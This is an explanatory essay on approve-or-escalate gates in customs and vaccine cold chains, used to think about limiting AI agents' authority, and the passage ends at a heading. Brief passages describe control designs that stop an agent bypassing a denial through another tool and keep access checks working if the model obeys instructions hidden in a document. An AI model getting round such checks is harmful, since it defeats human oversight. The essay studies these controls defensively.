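# Approve-or-escalate automation in logistics and what it shows about limiting the authority of AI agents

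## What an approve-or-escalate gate is and how its threshold is set

In approve-or-escalate automation, a machine checks each case and either approves it or hands it to a person. It may do nothing else. Logistics companies and border authorities have long worked this way, mostly with simple tools such as labels that change colour, lists of rules, and statistical models that score risk. Some of them now use AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that choose and carry out actions with software tools. The practice has some bearing on AI safety because anyone who deploys an agent has to decide what it may do without asking, and permission to approve or escalate is about the smallest permission that still saves people work.

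Suppose a freight forwarder in Shanghai wants to fly a box of machine parts to Frankfurt. Before an airline loads it, the forwarder must file a short set of data with the Import Control System 2 (ICS2), which European Union customs authorities use to vet incoming cargo. The data cover the sender, the recipient, the waybill numbers, and the description, weight and number of packages. The European Commission's tax and customs department (DG TAXUD) describes what happens next in its manual *ICS2 Operational guidance for air cargo general* (2024). Customs assess each consignment separately, even when one filing covers several. If the assessment raises no concern, the forwarder receives an "assessment complete" message and the airline can load the box. Otherwise customs send a referral, which according to a European Union leaflet can be a request for more information, a request to screen the box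 to the standard for high-risk cargo and report the result, or, where customs have identified a security threat, a "Do Not Load" message.

The box either flies based on its paperwork or waits until somebody answers a question about it. ICS2, as DG TAXUD describes it, is a messaging system built around a customs risk assessment, not an AI agent.

A gate is the point at which a box, a vehicle or an action in a computer system either proceeds or stops. Approve-or-escalate authority is permission only to approve a case or to escalate it, which means handing it to a person or a stricter check. A gate can make two kinds of error. A false release lets through something that should have been stopped, such as a box containing an incendiary device, while a false hold stops something harmless, such as a box of machine parts that then misses its flight. The owner of a wrongly held box notices within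 hours and complains, but a false release may never be discovered unless there is a fire. This difference puts steady pressure on whoever runs the gate to loosen it.

### Authority and autonomy

An approve-or-escalate gate separates an agent's authority from its autonomy, which people often confuse when they discuss how far to trust a machine. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a paper on supply chains, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) define authority as which decisions an agent may make and autonomy as how independently it makes them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw nearly the same distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, but they use "agency" for what the system has the means to do. In their example, an agent with access only to a calculator can do very little, but its autonomy is high if it runs all day in the background and nobody checks its sums. Another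 agent with a web browser and a dozen other tools can do much more, but its autonomy is low if it consults its user at every step.

An approve-or-escalate gate resembles the calculator. Its authority is tiny, and within that authority it may act thousands of times a day without supervision.

The usual scales of automation do not show the scope of an agent's authority well. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to its user only in specified risky situations. This describes both a parcel gate and an agent that runs a firm's purchasing and asks for a signature above £50,000. The two could do very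 different amounts of damage in an unsupervised hour, but they share a level because the scale measures independence and not scope. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the system's capability. Trumpler and colleagues found some support for that separation in a simulated supply-chain game, where an agent's autonomy score was only weakly linked to costs, and more autonomy helped upstream firms but hurt downstream ones.

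Bounded autonomy means that a system acts without supervision within a fixed, narrow set of permitted decisions. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, use the term a little differently. In their design for business software, a language model interprets what a user wants and proposes an action, and the business application checks the proposal against its own permissions and rules before executing it, with human approval for sensitive work. The model never acts directly, whereas at a customs gate the machine's approval can itself release the goods. In both cases, the limit doesn't depend on the judgement of the system it limits. Sohail and Haider regard safe operation as a problem of architecture more than of model quality, and this view also fits older gates.

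Such a limit sorts actions into three sets: those the system may take alone, those it may take only after escalation, and those it may not take at all. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) formalizes this division in a proposed architecture for AI agents in banks. It starts with every action an agent could perform and filters out those that are prohibited regardless of who approves them. A second filter selects the remaining actions that the agent may currently take on its own, given its role and the risk of the situation. Actions that pass the first filter but not the second need escalation. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, also divides actions into authorized, needs approval and denied. It requires that ordinary program code outside the model do the sorting,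 and it forbids an agent to bypass a denial through another tool or agent.

In the case of the box in Shanghai, a machine at the gate might release low-risk consignments alone and higher-risk ones only after a person has agreed. The machine would be forbidden to rewrite the sender's declaration or lower the risk score. Whether it needs approval to release a consignment depends on an estimate of risk, so an error in the estimate can let it release a dangerous consignment unaided. The ban on rewriting declarations does not depend on any estimate, so such an error cannot lift it. Most of the difficulty in designing a gate is deciding where to draw the line between release and escalation.

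### Deriving the threshold

Four quantities fix that line in the simplest case. Let p be the chance that a consignment is bad, L the loss if a bad one gets through, c the cost of escalating any consignment, good or bad, and d the share of bad consignments that review catches. Releasing a consignment costs pL on average. Escalating it costs c for certain, plus the average loss from bad consignments that the reviewer misses, which is p(1 − d)L. Escalation is the cheaper course when

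pL > c + p(1 − d)L

Multiply out the bracket and pL cancels from both sides. What remains is pdL > c, or

p > c/(dL)

With c = £20, L = £10,000 and d = 0.8, the threshold is 20/8,000, or 0.25%, so the gate should escalate any consignment with more than a 1 in 400 chance of being bad. The great majority of escalated consignments may therefore be good even when the gate works correctly, and a low hit rate among reviewed cases does not prove that the threshold is badly set.

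If d falls to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 0.5%. Releasing a consignment with p = 0.4% costs £40 on average. With the better reviewers, escalating it costs £28 (£20 for the review plus £8 for what they miss), so it should go to review. With the worse reviewers, escalating it costs £44 (£20 plus £24), so it should be released. Perhaps surprisingly, the gate should therefore escalate less when reviewers are worse, because each £20 review prevents less loss. Improving the reviews would be better than raising the threshold.

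The loss L varies far more than the other terms. For unpaid duty it may be a few hundred pounds. If L is £10 million, as it might be for a threat to an aircraft, the threshold drops to one chance in 400,000, and nobody can estimate the risk of a particular box that finely. A sensible gate then doesn't use the calculation and sends everything of a certain description to a stricter check.

The formula also leaves out false holds, except for any ordinary delay included in c. If reviewers wrongly stop a share f of the good consignments they see, and each mistake costs H, escalation costs an extra (1 − p)fH on average. The threshold then becomes (c + fH)/(dL + fH). If reviewers wrongly stop one good consignment in twenty at £200 a time, the original 0.25% rises to about 0.37%. The increase is large because nearly all of the consignments are good.

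Manufacturers reached a similar rule for incoming parts. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) recounts how W. E. Deming, the American writer on quality, attacked the sampling of deliveries in 1986 as a waste of money. Deming proposed inspecting either everything or nothing, depending on the ratio between the cost of inspecting a unit and the cost of letting a defective one through. This follows from the algebra above, because if every item in a batch has the same p, either all of them are worth reviewing or none are. Cost alone never justifies opening a random tenth of them, but a random sample is still useful for finding out what p is.

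In pattern recognition, the same idea is called the reject option. "Reject" here means that a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories, declines to give an answer. C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best possible rule for declining and showed how the error rate relates to the rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates Chow's rule. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 − c. With c = 0.05, it answers when it is 97% sure and declines when it is 94% sure. A gate whose only possible answer is "good" has a probability p of being wrong, so by Chow's rule it declines once p reaches c. This is the threshold c/(dL) when L = 1 and the reviewer never misses anything (d = 1).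 In logistics, d matters a good deal because the reviewer is often a tired person inspecting by torchlight, who may miss problems.

Chow's rule is optimal if p is the true probability. In practice p is an estimate, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimates contain errors. The paper proposed setting a separate threshold for each class of data. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues go further and call Chow's rule inappropriate for estimated scores. They prefer to set the threshold from the classifier's measured error rates on test data.

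This objection is serious at thresholds as low as 0.25%. If customs officers open 1,000 consignments of one kind of goods and catch every bad one, they should expect to find two or three at a true rate of 0.25% and five at 0.5%. But goods with the lower rate will produce five or more by chance about one time in nine. Telling the two rates apart takes several thousand inspections, and by then the smugglers may have switched to other goods.

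A gate that relies only on p can also miss novel cases, and adjusting the threshold cannot fix this. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a case lies in a region where the model is known to be unreliable, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the model's training data. A model that estimates only how likely each answer is, given the facts of the case, cannot detect that the facts themselves are unusual, so it may give a new kind of contraband a very low p. To catch novel cases, a gate needs a separate test, such as a measure of how much a consignment differs from all earlier ones, and that test must be able to trigger escalation even when p is small.

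### Review capacity

A real gate has a limited number of reviewers, but so far c has been fixed, as if another reviewer could always be hired for £20. Review capacity is the number of escalated cases that people can examine properly in a given time. A gate that receives 10,000 consignments a day and escalates 4% of them sends 400 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, these take 100 hours, which requires 13 reviewers working eight-hour days. Those 13 can handle 416 cases a day, so they have room for only 16 more.

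If the escalation rate doubles to 8%, perhaps because somebody lowered the threshold after a scandal, the gate escalates 800 cases a day and the same staff fall behind by 384 a day. After five days the backlog is 1,920 cases, which would take the whole team more than four and a half days to clear if no new cases arrived. The staff are overwhelmed even though 92% of consignments still pass straight through.

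The reviewers might keep up by hurrying, but to finish 800 cases in the same hours they would have to spend under eight minutes on each, and d would very probably fall. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds such an effect into a system that assigns cases to a model or to a person. It treats human performance as varying with the workload the person has already carried, and it sets lower and upper limits on that workload. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give a separate reason for a lower limit. They point out that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent, and they want regular practice on realistic cases and periodic recertification. Since d can fall from either too much work or too little, a designer who treats it as a constant will set the threshold wrongly in both cases.

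The other course is to review only as many of the riskiest cases as the staff can handle. Suppose that the 416 riskiest consignments of the day all have p above 0.6%. A consignment just below that line costs £60 to release and only £32 to escalate, so releasing it for lack of a reviewer wastes £28. An additional reviewer, who could take 32 cases a day, would save nearly £900 a day after the cost of the reviews, which is a useful figure when arguing about budgets. A threshold set this way can reflect how many people the office employs, even if the office officially explains it in terms of risk.

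*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the general form of this problem for language models that answer questions and pass doubtful ones to a queue of experts. The system compares the expected cost of an error with the full cost of one more referral, including the extra wait for later cases. In the notation used above, c rises as the queue grows, which raises the threshold. In simulations on sets of mathematical and medical questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when the experts could deal with each question before the next one came, but it made a great deal of difference when they were slower.

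Their model assumes that experts are always right (d = 1), which is generous. It also limits the length of the queue. Once the queue is full, the system cannot refer anything and accepts the AI model's answer whatever the risk. This is reasonable for a question-answering service, but at a border it would let dangerous goods through without review whenever the queue was full.

Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If early results make a category look safer than it is, the system stops referring cases in that category and gets no evidence that could correct the mistake. Their method therefore assumes the worst about any category with few reviewed cases, and refers more of its cases until the evidence improves. This uses up review capacity when the designers know least about how much they need.

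### The four parts of a gate

A working gate has four parts. A measurement supplies the facts about a case, such as a temperature or a declared weight. A rule, which includes the threshold, turns the measurement into approval or escalation. A default on silence determines what happens to an escalated case when nobody decides in time. Enforcement of a hold physically or legally keeps a stopped consignment from moving. The threshold formula covers only the rule and assumes the other three parts work.

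Older British customs software built a default outcome into its routing. *Outline of CHIEF computer facilities*, part of an internal manual from HMRC, the UK tax and customs authority, lists the routes that the CHIEF system could assign to an import or export declaration. Route 1 required an officer to examine the documents, Route 2 required an officer to examine both the documents and the goods, and Route 6 gave immediate clearance. On Route 3, the trader had to submit documents within a short period, during which customs could examine them, and the entry cleared automatically when the period ended. An entry could therefore clear because an officer had found the documents in order or because no one had looked at them. A later British system for food imports also cleared cases automatically if no one decided them within a set time.

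American law does the opposite. Under the US Code (2018), goods that customs officers do not release within five working days of presentation count as detained. The U.S. Court of International Trade explains that if there is still no final decision on admissibility 30 days after presentation, the law treats the lack of a decision as a decision to exclude the goods, which the importer can protest and take to court. ICS2 takes a third approach. If cargo arrives before the risk assessment is finished, customs do not release it for the next formality until somebody has made a decision.

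Each of these choices determines who is harmed by delay. Release on silence exposes the public to unexamined goods, while the other two burden the trader, which is especially hard on one who sells fresh fish. The effect on safety can be large. Suppose a timer releases whatever the 13 reviewers with 800 cases a day do not reach. They examine 52% of the escalated cases and catch 80% of the bad ones among those. Unless they manage to pick out the worst cases, review stops about 42% of the bad consignments that the machine escalated, even though the reviewers are as good as before and the threshold has not changed.

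Enforcement can fail just as quietly. DG TAXUD says nobody may load goods under a "Do Not Load" message. For other open referrals, it says the parties should close them before loading, but it describes whether to fly the goods in breach of EU customs and aviation security law as "a commercial decision of the carrier". The hold in that case is a legal duty backed by penalties, but it does not prevent the airline from flying the goods.

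Software can have stricter holds, at least in principle. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* describes a control point that halts the agent's run and saves its state when an action needs approval. It also requires access checks to keep working even if the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document it has read. A given company may not build its controls this way. The comparison suggests asking of any gate what would happen, mechanically, if the party told to stop did not stop.

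### Logistics as a source of evidence

Arguments about the safe use of AI agents often have to rely on laboratory tests and a short record of deployment. Logistics offers a longer record. Its gates make the same decision so often that even rare failures can be counted. The outcomes are also physical, so whether a vaccine spoiled or a lorry turned up at the inspection post does not depend on what the software recorded. Because public health and public money are at stake, auditors, courts and parliamentary committees have investigated some of the failures and published their findings, including information that the operators were unlikely to volunteer.

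Nobody built these systems as experiments in AI safety. They seldom have a control group, and their operators changed staffing, rules and equipment at the same time, so it is often impossible to tell which change produced a result. Records of false holds are usually better than records of false releases, for the reason given earlier. Most of the machines are labels, fixed rules or classifiers, and only a few recent ones, such as those UPS uses in customs clearance, are AI agents. A label, unlike an agent, cannot search for another way to get the goods through. The older gates can therefore show how well narrow authority works when the machine does nothing unexpected and the problems come from the measurement, the staffing, the timer or the barrier.

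## The vaccine vial monitor, a label that decides whether a dose may be used

When the power fails overnight at a rural clinic, a nurse has to decide the next morning whether the vaccines in the refrigerator still work. Heat damage is usually invisible, but many vials carry a printed label, the vaccine vial monitor (VVM), with a chemical that darkens as it accumulates heat and never lightens again. The label contains no software and can only change colour. In *How vaccine vial monitors help protect children against disease* (2026), a photo essay by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, a health worker in Indonesia explains that people in many clinics assume a power cut has ruined everything. Without the label, staff might needlessly throw away an entire supply.

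The label therefore guards against both false releases, in which a child receives a heat-damaged dose, and false holds, in which a good dose is thrown away. It is a cruder check than the ones at customs because it has no escalation step. A vial is either used or discarded, and nobody reviews the ones that fail.

### Reading the label

The label is a circle with a small square inside it that starts out lighter than the circle. According to *What is VVM and how does it work?*, an explainer from Sri Lanka's Epidemiology Unit, health workers may use the vaccine while the square is lighter than the circle, but must not use it once the square matches the circle or is darker. The circle shows the threshold shade next to the square, which makes the two easier to compare. The explainer illustrates this with three squares whose shades differ by up to about 5%. Most people would struggle to put them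 in order, but when similar squares are set inside a reference circle, the one that matches is easy to pick out. A square only slightly lighter than the circle must still be hard to judge, so careful readers probably make most of their mistakes near that point.

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets the technical standard. Its *Vaccine Vial Monitor* (2020) defines the end point as the moment when the square exactly matches the circle, and names each category of label for the number of days it takes to reach the end point at 37 °C. A manufacturer picks the category that suits its vaccine. Slides from the company that makes the labels (Pearman, 2025) list which vaccines carry which category. The pentavalent vaccine in the table protects against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, hepatitis B and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b.

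| Category | Time to end point at 37 °C | At 25 °C | At 5 °C | Vaccines that carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVM2 | up to 2 days | not specified | up to 225 days | oral polio, some influenza |
| VVM14 | up to 14 days | up to 90 days | at least 3 years | pentavalent, yellow fever, malaria |
| VVM30 | up to 30 days | up to 193 days | at least 4 years | hepatitis B, human papillomavirus, tetanus toxoid |

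Other categories last from half a day to about 250 days at 37 °C. Exposure adds up across temperatures. For example, a VVM14 label that has spent seven days at 37 °C and 45 days at 25 °C has used half its allowance at each temperature, so the vial can no longer be used.

The tolerances are fairly tight for a printed label. After the rated time at 37 °C, at least 95% of the labels must have reached the end point, but after the same time at 35 °C, no more than 5% may have.

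Even a well-made label is useless if the vaccine spoils before the label reaches its end point. According to DCVMN's *Choice of VVM category* (2018), slides published by a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries, companies should heat their vaccines until they fail and measure how fast they degrade. The label's darkening curve need not have the same shape as the vaccine's degradation curve. Kartoglu and Milstien (2014), in *Tools and approaches to ensure quality of vaccines throughout the cold chain*, accept a match if the label reaches its end point before the vaccine falls below its stated potency at the relevant temperatures. A dose may therefore still be good when its label reaches the end point. Rejecting some good doses to reduce the number of spoiled ones used is the right trade-off, because a spoiled dose leaves a child unprotected.

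### How heat adds up

Both the ink and the vaccine change faster when they are warm. The usual description is the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of a reaction is

k = A e^(−E/RT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, E is the activation energy (the energy barrier to the reaction), R is the gas constant and A is a constant for the particular reaction. Because T is in the exponent, a modest rise in temperature can multiply the rate. If E/R is 10,000 K, a reaction runs about 11.15 times as fast at 25 °C as at 5 °C, and about 0.26 times as fast at −5 °C as at 5 °C.

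Mean kinetic temperature turns a varying temperature record into one number on this basis. It is the constant temperature that would have caused the same total degradation over the same period. For n readings at equal intervals,

T_K = (E/R) / (−ln[(e^(−E/RT₁) + e^(−E/RT₂) + … + e^(−E/RTₙ)) / n])

*Continuous Monitoring of Shelf Lives of Materials by Application of Data Loggers* credits the method to Haynes, who wanted a single temperature for testing the shelf life of drugs stored where the temperature varied with the weather. Judging a short temperature excursion is a different use, and the paper advises caution there. *Mean kinetic temperature evaluations through simulated temperature excursions and risk assessment* (Jenkins, Cancel and Layloff, 2022) uses an activation energy of 83.144 kJ/mol when the manufacturer's data are missing. Dividing this by the gas constant R gives the 10,000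 K above.

Take a vial that should stay between 2 °C and 8 °C and spends 23 hours of a day at 5 °C and one hour at 25 °C. Counting an hour at 5 °C as one unit of ageing, the day comes to 23 + 11.15 = 34.15 units, or 1.423 an hour. The temperature that ages a vial 1.423 times as fast as 5 °C follows from

1/T_K = 1/278.15 − ln(1.423)/10,000

which gives about 7.8 °C, just inside the limit. With two hours at 25 °C the total is 44.3 units and the mean kinetic temperature about 9.8 °C, well outside it. The ordinary average for that day is only 6.7 °C.

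If the warm hour were instead at −5 °C, the vial could freeze, and freezing ruins some vaccines. Yet the day would total 23.26 units, with a mean kinetic temperature of about 4.8 °C, which looks slightly better than a day with no excursion.

These calculations illustrate the principle and do not use the label's own calibration. WHO's figures for VVM30, 30 days at 37 °C and 193 days at 25 °C, imply an E/R of roughly 14,300 K. At that value, an hour at 25 °C counts for about 31 hours at 5 °C. The day with a single warm hour, which passed with a mean kinetic temperature of 7.8 °C, now fails at about 9.5 °C. The activation energy determines how strict the check is, so anyone who uses a default value for an unfamiliar product is guessing at that strictness.

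The averaging period matters too. Two hours at 25 °C fail when averaged over one day, but averaging over two days lowers the figure to 7.8 °C, which passes. The label avoids this problem because it adds up heat and never divides by time. Anyone who relies on the average needs additional rules. For drugs stored at room temperature, USP, the body that sets American drug standards, caps excursions at 24 hours and does not let time in cold storage offset them. Sensitech, which sells temperature monitors, describes another USP category called "controlled cold". It limits the mean kinetic temperature to 8 °C and prohibits any temperature below 2 °C or above 15 °C. Under those rules, the hour at 25 °C and the hour at −5 °C would both fail, whatever the average.

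### The label in use

Field evidence on whether the label saves vaccine is much less clear than the chemistry. In one test, during a polio campaign in Chad, Zipursky and colleagues (2011) kept oral polio vaccine outside the cold chain, the refrigerators and cold boxes that normally carry vaccines from factory to patient. According to the scoping review *How the use of vaccines outside the cold chain*, the vials were exposed to temperatures of up to 47.1 °C, and six had reached the discard point by the end of the second day. A rule to discard any vial found warm would have meant discarding all of them. But the vaccine came from a single batch, the design did not allow a detailed comparison of heat exposure, potency and label colour, and the six discards don't establish a general wastage rate.

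New Zealand has bigger numbers for a related device, a card with heat and freeze monitors that travels with a vaccine shipment instead of being fixed to a vial. *Assessing the effectiveness of cold chain management for childhood vaccines* covers cards that accompanied a random 5% of childhood vaccines from 2002 to 2008. Among correctly completed cards, the share showing heat exposure fell from 38% to 7% and the share showing freezing from 16% to 2%. Overall wastage fell from 17% to 2%, for an estimated saving of nearly NZ$4 million a year. The study had no comparison group, and only 38.5% of the 21,431 cards came back correctly filled in, so the clinics that replied may have been the careful ones. Still, a fall that large is hard to attribute to incomplete returns alone, and the most likely explanation is that managers learned from regular reports which parts of the chain to fix.

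Neither study measures how many heat-damaged doses people used. A study of vaccination outreach in rural Uganda, *Gaps in vaccine management practices during vaccination outreach sessions in rural settings*, comes closer. At 8 of the 16 health facilities the researchers observed, staff preparing for a session did not check the vial monitors. Most of the health workers they interviewed did not know how to, and some did not know what the label was. One would give a vaccine at "stage 1" but was unsure about stages 2 and 3. The Sri Lankan explainer describes such stages as arbitrary and recommends that trainers drop them. The worker's answer suggests a reason, since a four-step scale had replaced a comparison that anyone could make.

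The researchers counted unread labels, not spoiled doses, so the harm could have been small. But nothing physically prevents a health worker from drawing a dose from a vial with a dark label, and a vial that nobody checks gets used. In the previous section's terms, the measurement and the rule are excellent, but enforcement depends entirely on a busy health worker remembering to look at the label.

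### Damage from freezing

Someone who reads the label carefully can still give a dose ruined by freezing, because freezing doesn't darken the label. In many vaccines, the active ingredient is bound to an aluminium salt that strengthens the immune response. Kartoglu, Özgüler and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the shake test for detecting freeze damage to adsorbed vaccines*, explain that freezing breaks this structure and the aluminium gathers into heavy grains. The vaccine permanently loses potency and is more likely to cause sterile abscesses. Cold slows the ink's colour change, so a vial that has frozen may have a lighter square than one kept at 5 °C throughout.

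Vaccines usually freeze because of efforts to keep them cool. Under the traditional rules for polio campaigns, as WHO's *Making use of Vaccine Vial Monitors* (2000) describes them, teams had to have ice at all times and stop work if it ran out. That made some sense for oral polio vaccine, which heat destroys quickly and freezing does not harm. It was dangerous for vaccines containing aluminium, because an ice pack straight from the freezer can freeze the vials beside it. Kartoglu and Milstien write that a single set of rules for every vaccine left the cold chain "too cold". Part of the evidence came from babies who developed tetanus although their mothers had received enough doses on time. Investigators discovered the false release only after these infants fell ill, when they found that freezing of tetanus vaccine was common.

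Estimates of how often vaccines get too cold vary with what researchers count. A systematic review cited by Kartoglu and Milstien found freezing temperatures in 14% to 35% of refrigerators or shipments, and in 75% to 100% of shipments tracked over the whole route. *The effect of cool water pack preparation on vaccine vial temperatures* reports that, in studies from 2006 to 2015, 19% of shipments in lower-income countries and 38% in higher-income ones fell below the recommended temperature. *Vaccine cold chain in general practices* reports that 15% of the 75 doctors' refrigerators studied got down to 0 °C. Das, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature integrity and exposure of vaccines to suboptimal temperatures*, monitored 223 storage devices in three Indian states and found vaccines below 0 °C for 14.8% of the time.

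A cold reading does not prove that a vaccine froze. *Cold-Chain Adaptability During Introduction of Inactivated Polio Vaccine in Bangladesh, 2015* reports that 13 of 30 vaccine carriers in cities spent over an hour below 2 °C, but none went below zero. Kartoglu and colleagues kept 117 vials at −2 °C for 24 hours, and all stayed liquid. The percentages above are therefore upper limits on damage, and the actual damage is probably well below them. However, *Vaccine Cold Chain Performance Across Seven Provinces and Two Seasons in Nepal* (Gautam, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers in India tested returned vials of diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, two-thirds showed freeze damage.

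Their own study shows that a route can have a good average temperature despite a period of severe cold. In 2025 they sent electronic loggers with vaccines from the central store in Kathmandu to clinics in all seven provinces, covering six routes in winter and seven in summer. Over 18,187 hours, the vaccines were between 2 °C and 8 °C more than 97% of the time. They were too warm for 155 hours and too cold for 272.5 hours. The lowest reading, −12.1 °C, came from a cold room on the Bagmati route in winter. Yet that route was in range 99.6% of the time, with a mean kinetic temperature of 5.6 °C. Every vial monitor the researchers read, on every route, was still at a usable stage.

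The labels showed heat exposure correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the freeze-sensitive pentavalent vaccine on those routes still worked, because nobody tested it for freezing.

### The shake test and freeze indicators

A health worker can check a suspect vial for freezing without a laboratory. The worker takes a second vial from the same batch, deliberately freezes and thaws it, then shakes both vials together and sets them side by side. The heavy grains in the deliberately frozen vial sink quickly. The suspect vial passes only if its contents settle more slowly. Otherwise it has frozen and must be discarded.

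To test how reliable this is, Kartoglu and colleagues trained five health workers who had never done it before and gave them 475 coded vials, of which 156 had frozen and 319 had not. The vials held eight kinds of vaccine from ten manufacturers. The health workers classified every vial correctly, matching the results of staff who examined the vials under a microscope without knowing the workers' answers. A perfect score on 156 frozen vials is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 97%.

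Earlier, a Canadian team had complained that a definite result could take 45 minutes, and an Indian study had reported poor results. Kartoglu and colleagues reply that the Indian participants had no frozen vial prepared as a control and had to answer after 15 minutes. In their own trial, most vaccines took one to five minutes, though one single-dose vial took 20. The reply is convincing about accuracy but less so about convenience, since a clinic has to sacrifice a vial for each batch it tests and someone has to stand and watch.

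Nobody would do the shake test on every vial, so freeze indicators pick out the suspect ones. In the shipping devices that Kartoglu and colleagues describe, an alarm trips after more than an hour at or below −0.5 °C, and staff can then use the shake test to decide whether to accept the vaccines. Together the two make a proper approve-or-escalate gate. The cheap device flags the shipment, and the stricter check saves vials that got cold without freezing. Kartoglu and Milstien list irreversible freeze indicators among the devices WHO recommends at every stage from the international flight to the clinic, but 15 of the 16 Ugandan facilities had no electronic one. Loggers like those shipped with Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine also record cold, but they travel with the shipment and not on each vial.

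Preventing freezing may cost less than detecting it. Gautam and colleagues cite a trial in Tunisia where replacing frozen packs with packs of another material, cooled to 5 °C, cut the risk of freezing in transport from 13.8% to 1.7%. Prevention matters most for vaccines that the shake test cannot check. Inactivated polio vaccine is freeze-sensitive but contains no aluminium salt, so it doesn't form the heavy grains that the test relies on. If an indicator trips, the clinic has no simple way to find out whether the dose still works.

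Even so, some people judge a vaccine's condition by the vial monitor alone. A hospital worker in Uganda told Gavi about relying "solely" on it. *Controlled temperature chain for vaccination in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of schemes that let vaccines leave the cold chain for a limited time, found ten studies that used it as the only indicator of a vaccine's condition. That is reasonable for oral polio vaccine, which keeps at −20 °C, but not for hepatitis B vaccine, which freezing can damage. A light square on a hepatitis B vial is good evidence that heat has not spoiled the dose, but even a more accurate ink would not show whether the vaccine had frozen.

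## Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine shipments and the people behind the alarms

Pfizer shipped its COVID-19 vaccine at about −75 °C, in boxes of dry ice that each carried an electronic logger. Unlike the label on a vial, the logger registered cold as well as heat. It sent its readings over mobile phone networks while the box was still travelling, so someone could step in before a spoiled dose reached a clinic.

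The shipping alarms followed business rules defined in advance, according to the trade magazine SupplyChainBrain. People decided what to do when an alarm went off. The logger was not an AI agent, though Pfizer mentions in its own account of the rollout that it used AI to spot problems on its production lines.

### From the factory to the clinic

Tanya Alcorn, who ran the vaccine's supply chain at Pfizer, explained the system in *Ingenious supply chain solutions for revolutionary vaccines*, an August 2021 article from the logistics company DHL. Each box held up to five trays of 195 vials each, or almost 6,000 doses, and stayed cold for ten days if unopened. Nearly all journeys took three days or less. The logger, from the Icelandic company Controlant, recorded temperature, light and location, and could detect tampering.

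An alarm went first to the tracking technology supplier's control tower, an office that watches shipments around the clock. Staff there triaged the alarm, then passed the case to the carrier's control tower or to Pfizer's own. Pfizer had worked out playbooks with the supplier and its carriers so that everyone knew beforehand how to respond. The carrier could often fix the problem itself. But a serious temperature excursion is irreversible, so after one Pfizer would typically stop the shipment and send a replacement immediately.

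In the threshold formula from the first section, H is the harm from wrongly stopping a good consignment. A replacement box already on its way reduces H, which justifies escalating at a lower risk of damage. Triage helps by keeping trivial alarms away from the few people who can judge serious ones. But it also adds a chance for error, since an analyst who dismisses a real alarm may prevent anyone else from looking at it until the box arrives.

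Missing readings also triggered alarms. When the first shipment for Panama left Pfizer's factory in Puurs, Belgium, its loggers were transmitting no temperature data. Panama's president was due at a vaccination event at nine the next morning. Pfizer's control tower received alerts at once, and a team met the aircraft, worked through the night to download and review the readings, and approved them. The loggers had a technical fault and the vaccine was fine. Pfizer presents this as a success, and it was, but the reviewers had to decide overnight with a head of state waiting, conditions that make it hard to reject a shipment.

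Controlant's *Receiving Your Shipment* tells clinic staff to hold down the logger's stop button for five seconds. If a red light then blinks every five seconds, or a black alarm icon appears, a temperature excursion may have occurred, and staff must follow their site's approved procedure for releasing shipments or call customer service. If neither appears, there was no excursion.

The instructions forbid staff to start vaccinating until they receive a "quality disposition report" from Controlant, which normally arrives within one to three hours and advises them on using the product. If it doesn't come, they upload the data by hand and keep waiting. Staff therefore hold the vaccine by default when they get no response, whereas some of the British customs entries described earlier cleared when a timer ran out. The extra step makes sense because the logger sits in a box of dry ice but its display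 stops working below 0 °C, and a weak signal can keep the readings from getting through.

Controlant's instructions do not specify whether a person or a program writes the report. In a press release (Controlant, 2020), Alcorn said that the platform was "automating quality and logistics processes", so software may well do part of the work. If software issues the favourable reports without a person's involvement, the system is a true approve-or-escalate gate.

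### The companies' figures

According to the DHL article, 99.996% of shipments between December 2020 and May 2021 met Pfizer's temperature and quality requirements, and about 3,000 boxes were in transit at any time. According to SupplyChainBrain, Pfizer's chief executive said that 99.99% of the company's vaccines reached their destination and were used. All these figures come from the companies involved.

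These figures don't fit together very well. The DHL article says 440 million doses travelled in "more than 15,000" boxes, but at 6,000 doses a box they would have needed over 73,000. The 99.996% success rate is also too high for 15,000 shipments, since a single failure would have lowered it to 99.993%. And if 3,000 boxes are in transit and most trips take three days or less, about 1,000 boxes must leave every day, so 15,000 would be gone in about two weeks. Perhaps somebody confused boxes with destinations, of which there were also almost 15,000. With 73,000 boxes, the success rate would mean three failures, which is believable, but an outsider cannot check it.

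Even a correct success rate would not show how well the alarms worked. We would also need to know how many went off, how many were false and how many temperature excursions the loggers missed. A box whose logger wrongly showed normal temperatures would probably count as a success. The packaging must also account for much of the success rate. Boxes that stay cold for ten days rarely trigger an alarm on a three-day trip, which keeps the number of cases low enough for people to review.

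### Michigan and Boston, January 2021

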